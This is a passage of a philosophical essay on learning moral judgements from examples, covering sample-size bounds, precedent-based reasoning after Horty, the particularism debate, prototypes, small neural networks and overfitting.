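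Each policy covers more cases than the one before and makes a stronger assumption. Cautious verdicts are accurate if some reasons structure fits all the correct verdicts, including those nobody has given yet. Semi-courageous verdicts are accurate if the learner's own structure extends to the new cases. Courageous verdicts also require that no further context property affects what matters. That assumption is reckless after a single case, because no context property can have made a difference in a sample of one. It becomes more reasonable as the sample grows and includes more varied contexts.

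### Where extrapolation fails

A learner can extrapolate badly by overlooking a new property. Before ventilators, a patient whose brain had permanently stopped functioning soon stopped breathing, and then the heart stopped. With a ventilator, the heart can keep beating. Suppose a learner has stored older verdicts about when surgeons may remove organs as a rule that mentions only the heartbeat. The rule definitely forbids removing organs from the new kind of patient, but it ignores brain function, which many people now consider decisive. Adding brain function to the vocabulary would not supply the right verdict, but it would stop a cautious learner from treating the new patient like earlier patients with beating hearts.

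Known properties can also occur in a new combination. Suppose a learner has judged that an official may accept a watch from a friend, and that she may choose which firm gets a contract. If it adds up what it has learned about each property, it will also let her accept a watch from a friend whose firm is bidding for a contract she awards. Neither property made an act wrong by itself, but together they create a conflict of interest. We should expect such cases if the holism of reasons is true, the view that a feature which counts for an act in one case may count against it, or not at all, in another.

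Finally, a case may be far from the sample even though its properties are familiar. Suppose that in every judged case someone well off could save one stranger's life for a few thousand pounds, and the verdict was that she must. The rule "always pay if you can save a life at that price" fits the sample. But if she can save another life after each donation, the rule requires her to keep giving until she has very little left. Some philosophers accept this conclusion, while others reject the rule because of it. It is hard to tell whether the extrapolation has failed, because our judgements are less secure in cases so far from ordinary life.

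A learner can't avoid all three failures by treating similar cases similarly, because what counts as similar depends on the vocabulary, as the "grue" example showed. But if we fix the vocabulary and a class of possible rules, we can calculate how many verdicts a learner needs.

### How many verdicts are enough?

Suppose a learner describes every act by ten yes-or-no properties, such as whether it breaks a promise, injures someone or has the consent of those it affects. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible descriptions. The learner receives verdicts on randomly drawn cases and adopts any rule that fits all of them, from a class H containing |H| rules. Let ε be the highest error rate on new cases that we can tolerate, and δ the highest tolerable probability of ending up with a worse rule. Then a sample of m verdicts is large enough if

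m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

The proof starts with a single rule whose error rate is above ε. This rule matches a random verdict with probability below 1 − ε, and m independent verdicts with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the probability that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives the bound.

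Now let the tolerable error be 0.1 and the required confidence 95%, so that δ is 0.05. If the verdict depends on only two of the ten properties, there are 45 ways to choose the pair. Each pair has four combinations of yes and no, and a rule can permit or forbid each combination, which makes 2⁴ = 16 rules per pair and 720 in total. (This counts some rules more than once, since "everything is permitted" appears under every pair. Without duplicates there are 472 rules, and the bound falls from 96 to 92.)

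| Rules the learner considers | Number of rules | Verdicts that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule using two properties | 45 × 2⁴ = 720 | 96 |
| Any rule using five properties | 252 × 2³² ≈ 1.08 trillion | 308 |
| Any rule at all | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 7,128 |

Because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of rules, going from 720 rules to over a trillion only about triples the verdicts needed. But a learner that considers every rule needs 7,128 verdicts, more than the number of possible descriptions. Asking about the descriptions one by one would take fewer. If they are all equally common, verdicts on 922 of them would keep the error rate within 10% without any extrapolation.

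Such a learner cannot extrapolate. For any description that nobody has judged, exactly half of the rules that fit the sample permit the act and the other half forbid it. The learner can judge new cases only if it excludes some rules in advance, and whether this can work for morality depends on whether moral judgement has a pattern.

Greater accuracy requires a much larger increase in sample size than greater confidence does. With two-property rules, raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases the required sample from 96 to 112, while keeping the confidence at 95% and reducing the tolerable error from 10% to 1% increases it from 96 to 958.

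The calculation assumes that the true rule is in the class. If that rule depends on three properties and the learner considers only two, then after enough verdicts probably no rule in the class will fit, and the bound doesn't cover what to do then. Errors in the verdicts can have the same effect. A learner can settle for the rule with the fewest mismatches, but the standard bound for that method is 2,054 verdicts instead of 96. That many suffice for 95% confidence that the chosen two-property rule has an error rate within 10 percentage points of the best one in the class. People reversed their verdicts in the trolley experiments, which suggests that the larger figure is more realistic.

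The calculation also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. A learner that has studied quarrels between neighbours has no guarantee that its verdicts about hospitals will be accurate. Even within one source, the error rate is an average. If 8% of cases involve children, a rule could be wrong about all of them and still meet the 10% standard. It could also be wrong about cases with rare combinations of properties, such as the case of the official's watch.

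According to Stenseke, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has interpreted results of this kind as a mathematical justification for Occam's razor. The two are connected because a language contains few short statements, so a learner that considers only short rules has a small class. But the bound depends on the number of rules, not their length, so a class of 720 long and peculiar rules needs the same 96 verdicts as a class of 720 short ones.

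Many moral rules also involve quantities, such as how many people an act would save, and then the class of rules may be infinite. *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018), which is about preferences in general, not just moral ones, gives the standard condition for learning to be possible: the class must have a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of cases for which the class contains a rule for every possible pattern of verdicts. For example, infinitely many rules permit breaking a promise if doing so saves at least some threshold number of people. None of them permits breaking the promise to save three people but forbids it to save eight, so the VC dimension of this class is 1. It is 11 for rules that add up weights for the ten properties and compare the total with a threshold, and 1,024 for unrestricted rules on those properties. The number of verdicts needed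 grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

### Applying the bounds to moral learners

*Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks* (Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues, 2018) applies the bound for finite classes to machines that learn moral decisions from examples. The paper treats moral behaviour as a function from contexts to actions. In its example, the context is an epidemic with a given mortality rate and contagiousness, and the actions include isolating patients and giving them an unsafe vaccine. If the machine's model has d adjustable numbers with k possible settings each, the class contains kᵈ rules, so the required sample grows linearly with d. At an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, 20 numbers with 100 settings each require 951 verdicts, and 40 require 1,873.

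By the same formula, a neural network with a billion adjustable numbers would need about 46 billion verdicts. Shaw and colleagues say that far fewer may be enough in practice. One explanation they mention is that neural networks implicitly favour the kinds of function that occur in nature, but they consider this restriction much too vague to guarantee anything about moral actions. They also concede that finding a suitable model and collecting enough examples may be harder than writing down the moral rules directly.

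They therefore propose a different test. Several machines would learn from one another's actions, each moving towards a weighted average of the others, until they agreed on a common way of deciding. They argue that such agreement is enough because we shouldn't hold machines to higher standards than people. However, agreement does not establish accuracy, since machines that share a prejudice can agree on it from the start. The proposal also lets each machine give less weight to others whose actions it classifies as immoral. This protects it from bad examples, but it would also let a prejudiced machine discount good ones.

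Letting the learner choose its questions, which is called active learning, can also reduce the number of verdicts it needs. In the earlier example of breaking a promise to save between one and ten people, the threshold has 11 possible values, including "never". The learner can find it with at most four questions by starting in the middle and discarding about half of the remaining values each time. In favourable conditions, active learning reduces the number of verdicts exponentially.

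Asking fewer questions makes each answer more important. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that the assumptions behind active learning may not hold for moral preferences, and that inaccurate predictions of moral judgements can do significant harm. In the promise example, one wrong answer sends the search to the wrong side of the threshold. The reversals in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's experiment are compatible with an error rate as low as 7% per answer. Even at that rate, the chance of at least one wrong answer in four is about 25%. The learner could ask each question several times, but that would undo some of the reduction in questions.

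Even with enough verdicts, finding a rule that fits them can be difficult, and Stenseke points out that the bounds ignore the computation this takes. Testing the 1.08 trillion five-property rules one at a time, at a million per second, would take more than twelve days. A faster method is to check, for each of the 252 sets of five properties, whether any two cases agree on all five but received different verdicts. If no two do, some rule using those properties fits. For many other classes of rules, nobody knows a comparably fast method.

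### Extrapolating from precedent

A learner can also extrapolate without first choosing a class of general rules. Casuistry is the method of deciding hard moral cases by comparing them with cases in which the verdict is clear. The philosophers Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived it in the 1980s, after working with an American commission on research ethics whose members often agreed about particular cases while disagreeing about the principles behind them. A learner that uses this method needs a way to tell when an old verdict settles a new case, because any two cases are alike in some respects and different in others.

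The philosopher John Horty's *reason model* describes the common law, in which courts have to follow earlier decisions. In the model, a case consists of factors, each favouring one of the two sides. When a court decides a case, it gives a reason, which is a set of factors favouring the winning side. The decision establishes that this reason has priority over all the factors on the losing side. A later court may decide a new case either way, as long as it doesn't reverse a priority established by earlier decisions.

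We can use the same method for promises. An emergency, inconvenience to the promiser, and early warning to the other person each favour permission to break a promise. The promise being solemn and the other person depending on it each count against permission. Two earlier verdicts serve as precedents.

| Case | Factors for permission | Factors against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | emergency, early warning | dependence | permissible, because of the emergency |
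| Precedent | inconvenience | solemn promise | impermissible, because the promise was solemn |
| New case A | emergency, inconvenience | dependence | permissible |
| New case B | inconvenience | solemn promise, dependence | impermissible |
| New case C | emergency | solemn promise | none |
| New case D | emergency | solemn promise, dependence | none |

Forbidding the act in case A would reverse the first precedent by giving dependence priority over an emergency. It doesn't matter that nobody gave early warning, because early warning was not the stated reason. In case B, permitting the act would give inconvenience priority over a solemn promise, contrary to the second precedent. The precedents don't establish whether an emergency has priority over a solemn promise, so cases C and D remain open.

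A learner that gave each factor a numerical weight would usually produce a verdict on case C, but the precedents would not determine which one. With weights of 3 for an emergency, 2 for dependence and 1 each for inconvenience and early warning, the learner matches both precedents whether a solemn promise has a weight of 2 or 4. Breaking the promise in case C is permissible if that weight is 2 and impermissible if it is 4.

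These five factors allow 19 new combinations with at least one factor on each side. The two precedents settle four of them and leave 15 open. If the learner knew the verdicts but not the reasons, the precedents would settle only two, because the learner could no longer ignore the absence of early warning.

Case D is a good case for the learner to ask about, although how much it learns depends on the answer. If someone decides that breaking the promise in case D is permissible because of the emergency, her verdict also settles seven of the other 14 open combinations. If she decides that it is impermissible, her verdict settles at most one other, since an additional factor in favour of permission could still change the result.

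We could also describe this process as rewriting a rule. The first precedent suggests the rule that one may break a promise in an emergency. Someone who decides that breaking the promise in case D is impermissible narrows the rule by adding "unless the promise was solemn and the other person depends on it". On a widespread view of the common law, courts may change earlier rules only by narrowing them, and the new rules must still give the original verdicts. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), Horty proves that this view is equivalent to the reason model. He prefers to see courts as building up a shared order of priority among reasons, by a procedure that is "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances".

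In *Supporting the Reason Model*, Horty (2025) also argues that his model draws a sharper line between distinguishing a precedent and overruling it. Forbidding the act in case D distinguishes the first precedent, because a solemn promise is an additional factor against the act, whereas forbidding it in case A would overrule that precedent.

Ilaria Canavotto and Horty have proposed that machines could acquire norms in the same piecemeal way. People would decide particular cases and give their reasons, and the machine would store the resulting priorities, so nobody would have to write out a complete morality in advance. The Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF) describes a related project led by Ciabattoni, Horty and Mateis. The project's aims include translating large collections of norms, such as traffic regulations, into a form that machines can use and explain, and deriving complex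 norms from simple decisions.

Precedent also extrapolates badly in some cases. The learner still needs a list of factors and can't take account of anything missing from it. It also assumes that adding a factor in favour of an act never makes the act worse. Suppose a precedent lets a teacher accept a bottle of wine from a parent because the parent is grateful. A present's value normally counts in favour of accepting it, so the model must also let the teacher accept a car from the grateful parent. To avoid this, someone has to notice that a present's value can also count against accepting it.

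The legal analogy is also weaker because a past moral verdict doesn't have the authority of a legal precedent. A court may have to follow a decision it considers mistaken, because people have planned their lives around the law and like cases deserve like treatment. A moral verdict doesn't bind later judges in this way. If it did, a careless verdict that the emergency made breaking the promise permissible in case D would settle seven other combinations for everyone who came later. A moral learner should therefore treat precedents as evidence and be readier than a court to overrule them.

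### When to give no verdict

Giving no verdict in cases C and D seems right, since either answer would go beyond what anyone has judged. A learner that keeps several possible rules can similarly withhold a verdict unless all the rules that fit the sample agree. If the true rule is among them, its verdicts are never wrong, but it may leave many cases undecided. A learner that considers all 2¹⁰²⁴ rules for ten properties will never give a verdict on a new description, because the rules that fit the sample always disagree about it.

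Withholding a verdict can also be worthwhile when the learner has some evidence. In the earlier case, wrongly permitting an act carries a loss of 9 and wrongly forbidding it a loss of 1. If asking a person carries a loss of 0.5, asking has the lowest expected loss when the probability that the act is permissible is between 0.5 and about 0.94. If the loss from asking is greater than 0.9, the learner should always decide for itself, because either permitting or forbidding will have a lower expected loss.

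The main objection is that someone who has to act can't withhold action the way a learner can withhold a verdict. A doctor who can't decide whether to tell a patient his diagnosis, and so says nothing, has withheld it for the moment. If a machine does nothing whenever it has no verdict, in practice it treats every act it hasn't learned about as forbidden, including rescues. If it goes ahead unless it finds a prohibition, it treats acts that nobody has considered as permitted. Either way, people get a verdict that no judgement supports, and they may not notice.

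A learner could also appear more accurate by giving verdicts only in easy cases, although people most want help with hard ones. We should therefore report coverage alongside accuracy, and check whether the cases left open have something in common. A learner may have an excellent overall record but be useless to a small minority if the cases it leaves open are mainly those that affect them.

These objections show that we need a plan for cases without a verdict, but they don't justify inventing a verdict. If there is time, the doctor can consult a colleague or find out what the patient wants to know. If there isn't, she can choose the option that is easier to reverse, which is to wait, since she can still tell the patient tomorrow but can't take the news back. Preferring the more reversible option is itself a moral rule, and it can be wrong, for example if the patient has only today to say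 goodbye to his family.

Collecting more verdicts will not always fill the gap either. In case C, people may not have considered whether an emergency outweighs a solemn promise, and then asking them will help. But they may have thought carefully and concluded that neither has priority. A learner should record that conclusion so that it does not keep requesting verdicts on a question people have already answered.

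## Whether moral judgement has a pattern that can be learned

Any learner that extrapolates, whether from a general rule or from precedents, assumes that the features of judged cases are a guide to the verdicts in new ones. Moral particularists think these features are a much looser guide than most moral philosophers suppose. The boldest form of particularism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, is the claim that there are no defensible moral principles. On a more cautious version, there may be some, but moral thought does not depend on them, and they are crutches that a morally sensitive person can do without. Generalists hold that moral thought does depend on a suitable stock of principles.

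### Reasons that change sides

Particularists usually begin with the holism of reasons, the view that a feature can count differently in different cases. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, supports holism with an example about belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. If you have taken a drag that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the red appearance is instead a reason to believe that the thing is blue, and not just an outweighed reason to believe that it is red. Dancy thinks that reasons for action work in the same way, as when illegality counts in favour of an act of protest, and that it would be strange if only moral reasons worked differently.

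The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes several ways context can have this effect. A remark's humour is often a reason to make it. If the remark would also be offensive, its humour may be no reason at all, so offensiveness is a *defeater*. An appreciative audience is an *enabler*, because without one the humour would not count in the remark's favour. An overly sombre mood is an *intensifier*, because it makes the humour a stronger reason than usual.

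Some philosophers reply that these cases describe the reason too narrowly. They say the full reason for making the remark is that it is funny, inoffensive and likely to amuse the people present, and that this fuller reason always counts in favour of making it. This reply preserves the idea that reasons are constant, but it makes them harder to learn. The more a reason includes, the less often it recurs, so the learner has fewer judged cases to use.

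Holism does not rule out moral principles. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge point out that a principle can state the conditions under which a reason changes. "Pleasure counts in favour of an act unless the pleasure is malicious" is a principle, although it makes pleasure count in some cases and not in others. They similarly read Kant as holding that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act when, and only when, it is consistent with the moral law. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". But if being good is the same thing as being a non-malicious pleasure, the principle about pleasure is not an accident. McKeever and Ridge seem right about this. Holism gives a learner reason not to assign each feature a fixed weight, but the learner could still find a pattern in many other ways.

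### Two places for holism in a reasons structure

Dietrich and List distinguish atomistic from holistic moral theories, and their framework has two places where context can change what a feature does. Suppose a simplified code requires people to be funny at parties and serious at funerals. As with the basket of sweets, we can represent it in two ways. Relevance can vary, so that only being funny matters at parties and only being serious matters at funerals, and the weighing can be additive. Or both properties can matter everywhere, along with whether the occasion is a funeral, and the weighing is then not separable:

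{funny} ▷ {serious}, but {serious, funeral} ▷ {funny, funeral}.

A theory can also combine varying relevance with non-separable weighing. Defeaters and enablers fit either representation, because they switch a reason off or on. Intensifiers change a reason's strength, which varying relevance cannot always represent. Suppose tact normally outweighs humour, but humour outweighs tact in an unduly sombre room. If both are relevant in both cases, varying their relevance cannot reverse the result. We have to make the weighing non-separable or add a new property, such as "funny in a sombre room".

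Someone could still state the code in one sentence. Even a much more complicated morality could be written out if only ten yes-or-no properties could ever matter. Those properties would form 1,024 sets and 523,776 pairs of sets, so someone could in principle list which set in each pair outweighs the other. That list would be a very ugly principle, but it would codify morality. To rule out codification altogether, particularists need a further claim, such as that the list of properties that might matter is endless.

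Selim Berker argues that particularists cannot easily deny that reasons combine in a regular way. They say that a reason "counts in favour" of an act. Because of holism, this cannot mean that it would also count in favour of other acts. If there is also no finitely statable way in which reasons combine to produce a verdict, it is unclear what the phrase means. Particularists could accept that there is such a way, but Berker thinks this would commit them to many exceptionless principles.

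### Do wrong acts have anything in common?

The philosopher John McDowell claims that however many acts we list to which a moral term applies, there may be no way to group exactly those acts together in non-moral terms. Philosophers call this *shapelessness*. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) explains why particularists who think that morality cannot be codified are committed to it. Wrong acts include killings and lies. If all wrong acts shared some non-moral property that right acts lacked, such as reducing happiness, we could state a principle connecting that property with wrongness.

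Shapelessness is compatible with *supervenience*, the widely accepted idea that two acts cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral way. Supervenience guarantees some true generalisations, such as the one we could in principle make by describing every possible wrong act in complete detail and joining the descriptions with "or". Both sides in the debate agree that this generalisation would not be a moral principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. It would not help a learner either, because each description applies only to exact duplicates of the act.

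### The argument from finite learning

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reject shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, which first appeared in 2000. They begin with how our judgements respond to non-moral information. We hear that someone broke a promise and think she acted wrongly. We change our minds when we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and change them back when we learn that many more people died as a result. As Tsu presents it, their argument from learning has three premises:

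1. We learn moral terms from a finite number of examples.
2. We can then apply these terms correctly to new cases.
3. The best explanation of this ability is that we have picked up a non-moral pattern that the old and new cases share.

They conclude that there must be such a pattern. They are prepared to accept holism and allow the pattern to be enormously complex. The cases need not all share a single feature. Suppose, as in Wittgenstein's discussion of games, that the first game shares a feature F₁ with the second, the second shares F₂ with the third, and the third shares F₃ with the fourth. Although no feature belongs to all four games, each has F₁, F₂ or F₃.

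The disjunction "has F₁ or F₂ or F₃" is more extrapolable than the trivial one that any four things satisfy, namely being one of the four. It can include a fifth game that nobody has seen before, whereas "is one of these four games" excludes every new game, whatever it is like.

The first premise is hard to deny, but a learner may have more than examples to draw on. Stich (2012), in *Moral Philosophy and Mental Representation*, compares morality with grammar. Noam Chomsky has long argued that children receive too little data to learn the rules of their language unless much of its structure is innate. Stich suggests that the same might be true of morality, in which case humans could acquire only a small subset of the logically possible moral systems. A human child might then learn a pattern from far fewer examples than a learner without that structure would need.

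The second premise assumes that people are competent with moral terms. Tsu mentions the objection, based on experiments, that people may have only a motley set of incoherent dispositions. The framing experiments give this some support, but most judgements in them did not change with the frame. The word "correctly" raises a more serious difficulty. A community of prejudiced landlords could apply "suitable tenant" to new applicants with perfect consistency. Their agreement would be evidence of a pattern in their judgements, but not that the judgements were right. The argument is therefore better support for a pattern in what people judge than for a pattern in moral truth.

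Most critics attack the third premise. Jay Garfield objects that creatures with limited minds could pick up a pattern only if it were short and clear, and that nobody has produced a convincing one even for "game". Jackson, Pettit and Smith could reply that we may know a pattern without being able to state it. Tsu thinks they would then have to explain how we learn something so complex. That is a fair demand, but grammar suggests such learning is possible. People can often tell that a new sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. A moral pattern could likewise be learnable even if it were too complex for anyone to state. Such a pattern would not give generalists the usable principles many of them want, and someone who had learned it might be unable to explain the judgements they based on it.

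### Similarity to a typical case

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues offer another alternative to the third premise. They found that people consistently rate some members of a category as more typical than others. For example, an apple is a more typical fruit than a lemon, and a lemon is more typical than a coconut. People also classify typical members faster, which would be surprising if they were checking a definition that applies equally to every member.

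Typicality seems to depend on having features that are common in the category. Stich describes how Rosch's group scored this. They asked people to list the features of various birds, and gave each feature a weight proportional to the number of birds for which people mentioned it. A bird's score is the sum of its features' weights. If there were only three kinds of bird, the scores might look like this:

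| | Feathers (3) | Flies (2) | Small (1) | Sings (1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | yes | yes | yes | yes | 7 |
| Vulture | yes | yes | no | no | 5 |
| Penguin | yes | no | no | no | 3 |

One explanation of these results is that people store a *prototype*, a set of features that characterises the best examples, and classify anything similar enough to it as a member. Others think that people store particular examples, such as a childhood dog, and compare new cases with those. Stich reports that neither theory seems complete.

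Tsu argues that if we learn moral terms through prototypes, we can apply them to new cases without having found anything that all the cases share. This seems to overlook that the cases may still fit a pattern. Suppose people classify an act as wrong if it has at least two of three features: it harms someone, it deceives someone, and it breaks a promise. A wrong act may lack any one of these features, but all wrong acts have at least two, and we can state that pattern in non-moral terms. Prototypes therefore give us reason to doubt that every wrong act shares a single feature, but not that there is a pattern.

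The reply works only if we can also describe similarity in non-moral terms. If we need moral understanding to see that a nod at an auction resembles a spoken promise, then the prototype theory does not answer McDowell.

### Sharing an outlook

McDowell thinks what unites the cases a moral term covers may lie partly in us. People can go on applying the term in the same way because they share interests, feelings and a sense of what is outrageous or forgivable. Tsu gives the example of a grown man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his elderly parents. A Chinese observer would recognise this as filial piety. An outsider could watch several such performances and notice everything they had in common without understanding why anyone called them pious. He would have little idea whether turning down a distant job to stay near one's parents was pious too.

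McDowell's explanation of how people extend moral terms is coherent, and it does not require the acts to share a non-moral pattern. He says only that there *need* be no such pattern, whereas Jackson, Pettit and Smith say that there *must* be one, so a coherent alternative is enough to weaken their argument. But his explanation allows for a pattern in the psychology of the people judging. A learner could in principle predict which acts people with a given outlook would call pious by modelling their interests and reactions, even if descriptions of the acts alone were not enough. Such a model would also reproduce the community's mistakes, and it would not explain what makes an act pious.

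McDowell also compares moral judgement to perception: a good person sees what a situation requires. But people often need to know whether an act would be wrong before they do it, and nobody can see a situation that has not occurred. *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, a handbook chapter, notes that our knowledge of hypothetical cases would be explained if basic moral knowledge were a priori, meaning that it does not depend on observation. The chapter reports that many people on both sides accept this explanation. This view is awkward for Dancy, because he has to say that people can know a priori that a feature is a reason in one particular case, although it might not be a reason in the next.

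Jackson, Pettit and Smith's second argument is that we apply words to things because of how the things are, so it would be incredible that we consistently used the same word for all wrong acts if they had nothing in common at the non-moral level. This is why we ask people who defend abortion but oppose infanticide to explain the difference. Tsu answers that people consistently call both jadeite and nephrite jade, even though the two have different structures and chemical compositions. He adds that whether two things are similar depends on how we measure similarity, and that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have not said which measure they mean.

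Jade shows that a word can have a settled use without one underlying nature, but it is a modest exception because the word covers only two minerals. Someone who has handled both can recognise new pieces of either, but has no basis for deciding whether a third mineral is jade. If wrongness likewise had a few unrelated varieties, a learner would need examples of each and could not anticipate a new one.

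### Principles with room for exceptions

Many philosophers look for a position between exceptionless principles and no principles at all. One option is a *hedged* principle, such as "other things being equal, lying is wrong". Pekka Väyrynen argues that a proper account of hedged principles is enough to explain moral wisdom. But the hedge could make the principle empty, so that it means only that lying is wrong except when it isn't. To avoid this, something other than the verdict must determine the exceptions. For example, if lying is wrong because it manipulates people without their consent, then bluffing at poker is an exception, since the players have agreed to it. A learner that stores the explanation along with the principle can recognise exceptions that nobody has listed.

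Richard Holton proposes that moral principles contain an unstated clause, "and that's it". For example, if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong. The clause means that, given the facts, no other moral principle supersedes this one. If the lie would save someone from a murderer, the clause is false and the conclusion doesn't follow. Holton can therefore hold that every moral truth has a principle that explains it, although no finite set of principles explains them all. A learner can act on the principles it has, but its conclusions are always provisional because it can never be sure that no other principle supersedes them.

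Mark Lance and Margaret Little allow more kinds of exception. They hold that lying is wrong in normal or privileged conditions. Conditions may not be normal because something more important is at stake, or because the principle no longer has a point, as in a game where deception is part of the fun. Holton's clause fits the first kind of exception better than the second, since deception in the game can be acceptable without a rival principle requiring it.

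Ravi Thakral compares moral principles to *generics*, statements such as "tigers have stripes" that can be true despite exceptions. Generics vary widely in how many exceptions they allow. "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is true even though most mosquitoes don't carry it, while "bishops move diagonally" allows no exceptions in chess. A learner that hears "stealing is wrong" therefore cannot tell from the sentence's form how often to expect an exception.

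People reason with such statements all the time. On Horty's account of defaults, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird may infer that Tweety flies, then withdraw the inference on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Tsu uses this as a further objection to Jackson, Pettit and Smith, because not all birds can fly. But we apply the default to things we already know to be birds. It doesn't explain how we recognise them, so it has little bearing on whether birds share a pattern.

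McKeever and Ridge think that the middle positions still depend on exceptionless principles in the background. In their view, a person of practical wisdom could judge reliably in a full range of new situations only if a finite number of features could be reasons, and a finite number of enablers and defeaters affected those reasons in regular ways. The wise person would then have at least an implicit grasp of a complete set of principles.

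Mark Schroeder replies that this assumes too much wisdom, and that more modest wisdom does not need exceptionless principles. Uri Leibowitz suggests that moral wisdom is a wide-ranging skill that can fail in completely new circumstances. These replies are persuasive if the question is what real people must know. We have little evidence that anyone judges well in every new situation, such as the one ventilators created. A learner can also do well without a complete set of principles if its patterns cover most of the cases it meets and it withholds judgement in the rest.

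### Networks without stated principles

Dancy has suggested that neural networks could help us understand how people classify situations without relying on principles. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, examines this suggestion using simple recurrent networks, which process a description piece by piece and keep a trace of the earlier pieces. The networks classify moral cases, but Guarini uses them to question whether such classification supports Dancy's particularism.

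Guarini's argument relies on the idea of a *surveyable* standard, one of limited length and complexity. When we argue by analogy, we say that one case is more like a second case than a third, often in several respects at once. He doubts that Dancy's particularism can explain these degrees of similarity. He proposes that when people say a feature counts for or against an act, they are trying to put one of these respects into words. If he is right, surveyable standards would have a role even for a learner that works by comparing cases.

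A very small network shows why there may be principles even when a network learns without being told any. In the code about parties and funerals, let f be 1 if a remark is funny and 0 otherwise, and let u be 1 if the occasion is a funeral and 0 otherwise. Suppose first that the network has a single unit, which permits a remark when w₁f + w₂u is at least a threshold t. It must forbid a serious remark at a party, so t is above 0. It must permit a funny remark at a party and a serious one at a funeral, so w₁ and w₂ must each be at least t. But then w₁ + w₂ is at least 2t, so the network also permits a funny remark at a funeral, which the code forbids.

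One more unit solves the problem. Let h be 1 if f + u is at least 2, and 0 otherwise, and permit a remark when

f + u − 2h ≥ 1.

The network gives the right verdict in all four cases, including the one in which humour has the opposite effect. A computer could find suitable numbers for it from the four verdicts, without anyone typing in a principle. Yet anyone who examined the finished network could work out that it permits funny remarks at parties and serious ones at funerals.

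A neural network with billions of parameters also has a finite description, but no one could grasp it as a whole. If the network accurately predicted people's verdicts on new acts, that would be evidence that those verdicts follow some pattern in its inputs. The pattern might not be entirely non-moral if people had described the acts with words like "murder" or "innocent", because they would already have done some of the moral classification. Accurate predictions also would not show that the pattern was simple enough to serve as a principle.

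Stated principles seem most useful when people revise their judgements. A network can adjust its numbers to fit a new verdict, but the adjustment alone gives no reason to think the new verdict is better than the old one. Stich describes how his students look for such reasons. Most of them think it permissible to raise pigs for food and horrifying to raise human infants for food, so he asks what the relevant difference is. He rules out intelligence at the start, because an adult pig is more intelligent than an infant. When they suggest the potential to become intelligent, he points out that some humans will never become more rational than a pig. They then suggest membership of our species, and he replies that we would not think it permissible to eat our neighbours if they turned out to belong to another species. Some students begin to doubt their original verdict about pigs, and a few have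 told him years later that they had been vegetarians ever since.

Stich himself is more sceptical. He argues that this exercise, like Plato's search for a definition of justice, makes most sense if people already tacitly know necessary and sufficient conditions and use them to judge each case. If the mind instead stores moral knowledge as prototypes, examples or stories, the conditions philosophers are looking for may not exist. This would help explain why the search has had so little success, and why moral teachers prefer parables and fables to definitions. It would also mean that the students' failure to find a principle was weak evidence against their verdict about pigs.

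The psychological evidence is indirect, however, because it comes mainly from categories such as fruit and birds. Stich knew of no studies of how people represent moral concepts such as justice. Typicality also does not rule out an exact definition. Most people would think of 7 before 1,083 as an example of an odd number, although both fit the definition equally well. Even if a student learned that she classified animals by comparing them with remembered examples, she could still ask whether the differences between a pig and an infant justified treating them so differently.

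## How the three criteria trade off

A student who wants to keep her verdicts about the pig and the infant can always add a clause to her principle, such as "unless the animal is human". Her principle then matches more of her judgements, but it is longer. If her verdict about pigs was mistaken, the clause preserves the mistake and extends it to animals she hasn't thought about. Statisticians call this overfitting, which means matching the errors and accidents of a sample in a way that reduces accuracy in new cases.

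### Fitting the errors along with the pattern

Suppose we ask people how much compensation someone owes for damaging a neighbour's property. For damage of £100, £200, £300, £400 and £500, they answer £100, £200, £400, £400 and £500. The pattern seems to be that people owe what the damage cost, and the third answer looks like a slip.

Let x be the damage and y the compensation, both in hundreds of pounds. One curve passes through all five answers exactly:

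y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 4)(x − 5)/4.

The straight line with the smallest total squared error is y = x + 0.2. It misses the third answer by £80 and each of the others by £20. But for damage of £600, the line gives £620 and the curve gives £1,600. For £700, they give £720 and £5,200.

Now suppose people say that £600 of damage calls for £600. We can find another curve that passes through all six answers:

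y = x − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 4)(x − 5)(x − 6)/12.

For damage of £700, this one gives −£800, so the neighbour would owe £800 to the person who damaged his property.

Williamson (2023) describes the general problem in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, a chapter of his book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*. A polynomial with n adjustable numbers can pass through any n measurements taken at different values of x. Each new measurement then requires a new polynomial, which may look quite different from the last, so the theory keeps changing. The flexible curve also hides the mistake, because it passes exactly through the £400 answer that stands out from the straight line.

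If the errors are random, we can calculate what flexibility costs. Suppose that each of n answers contains an independent error with mean zero and variance σ², and that we choose the p adjustable numbers of a polynomial to minimise the squared error. If the polynomial is flexible enough to include the true pattern, its average squared error will be

σ²(1 − p/n) on the original answers, and σ²(1 + p/n) on fresh answers to the same questions.

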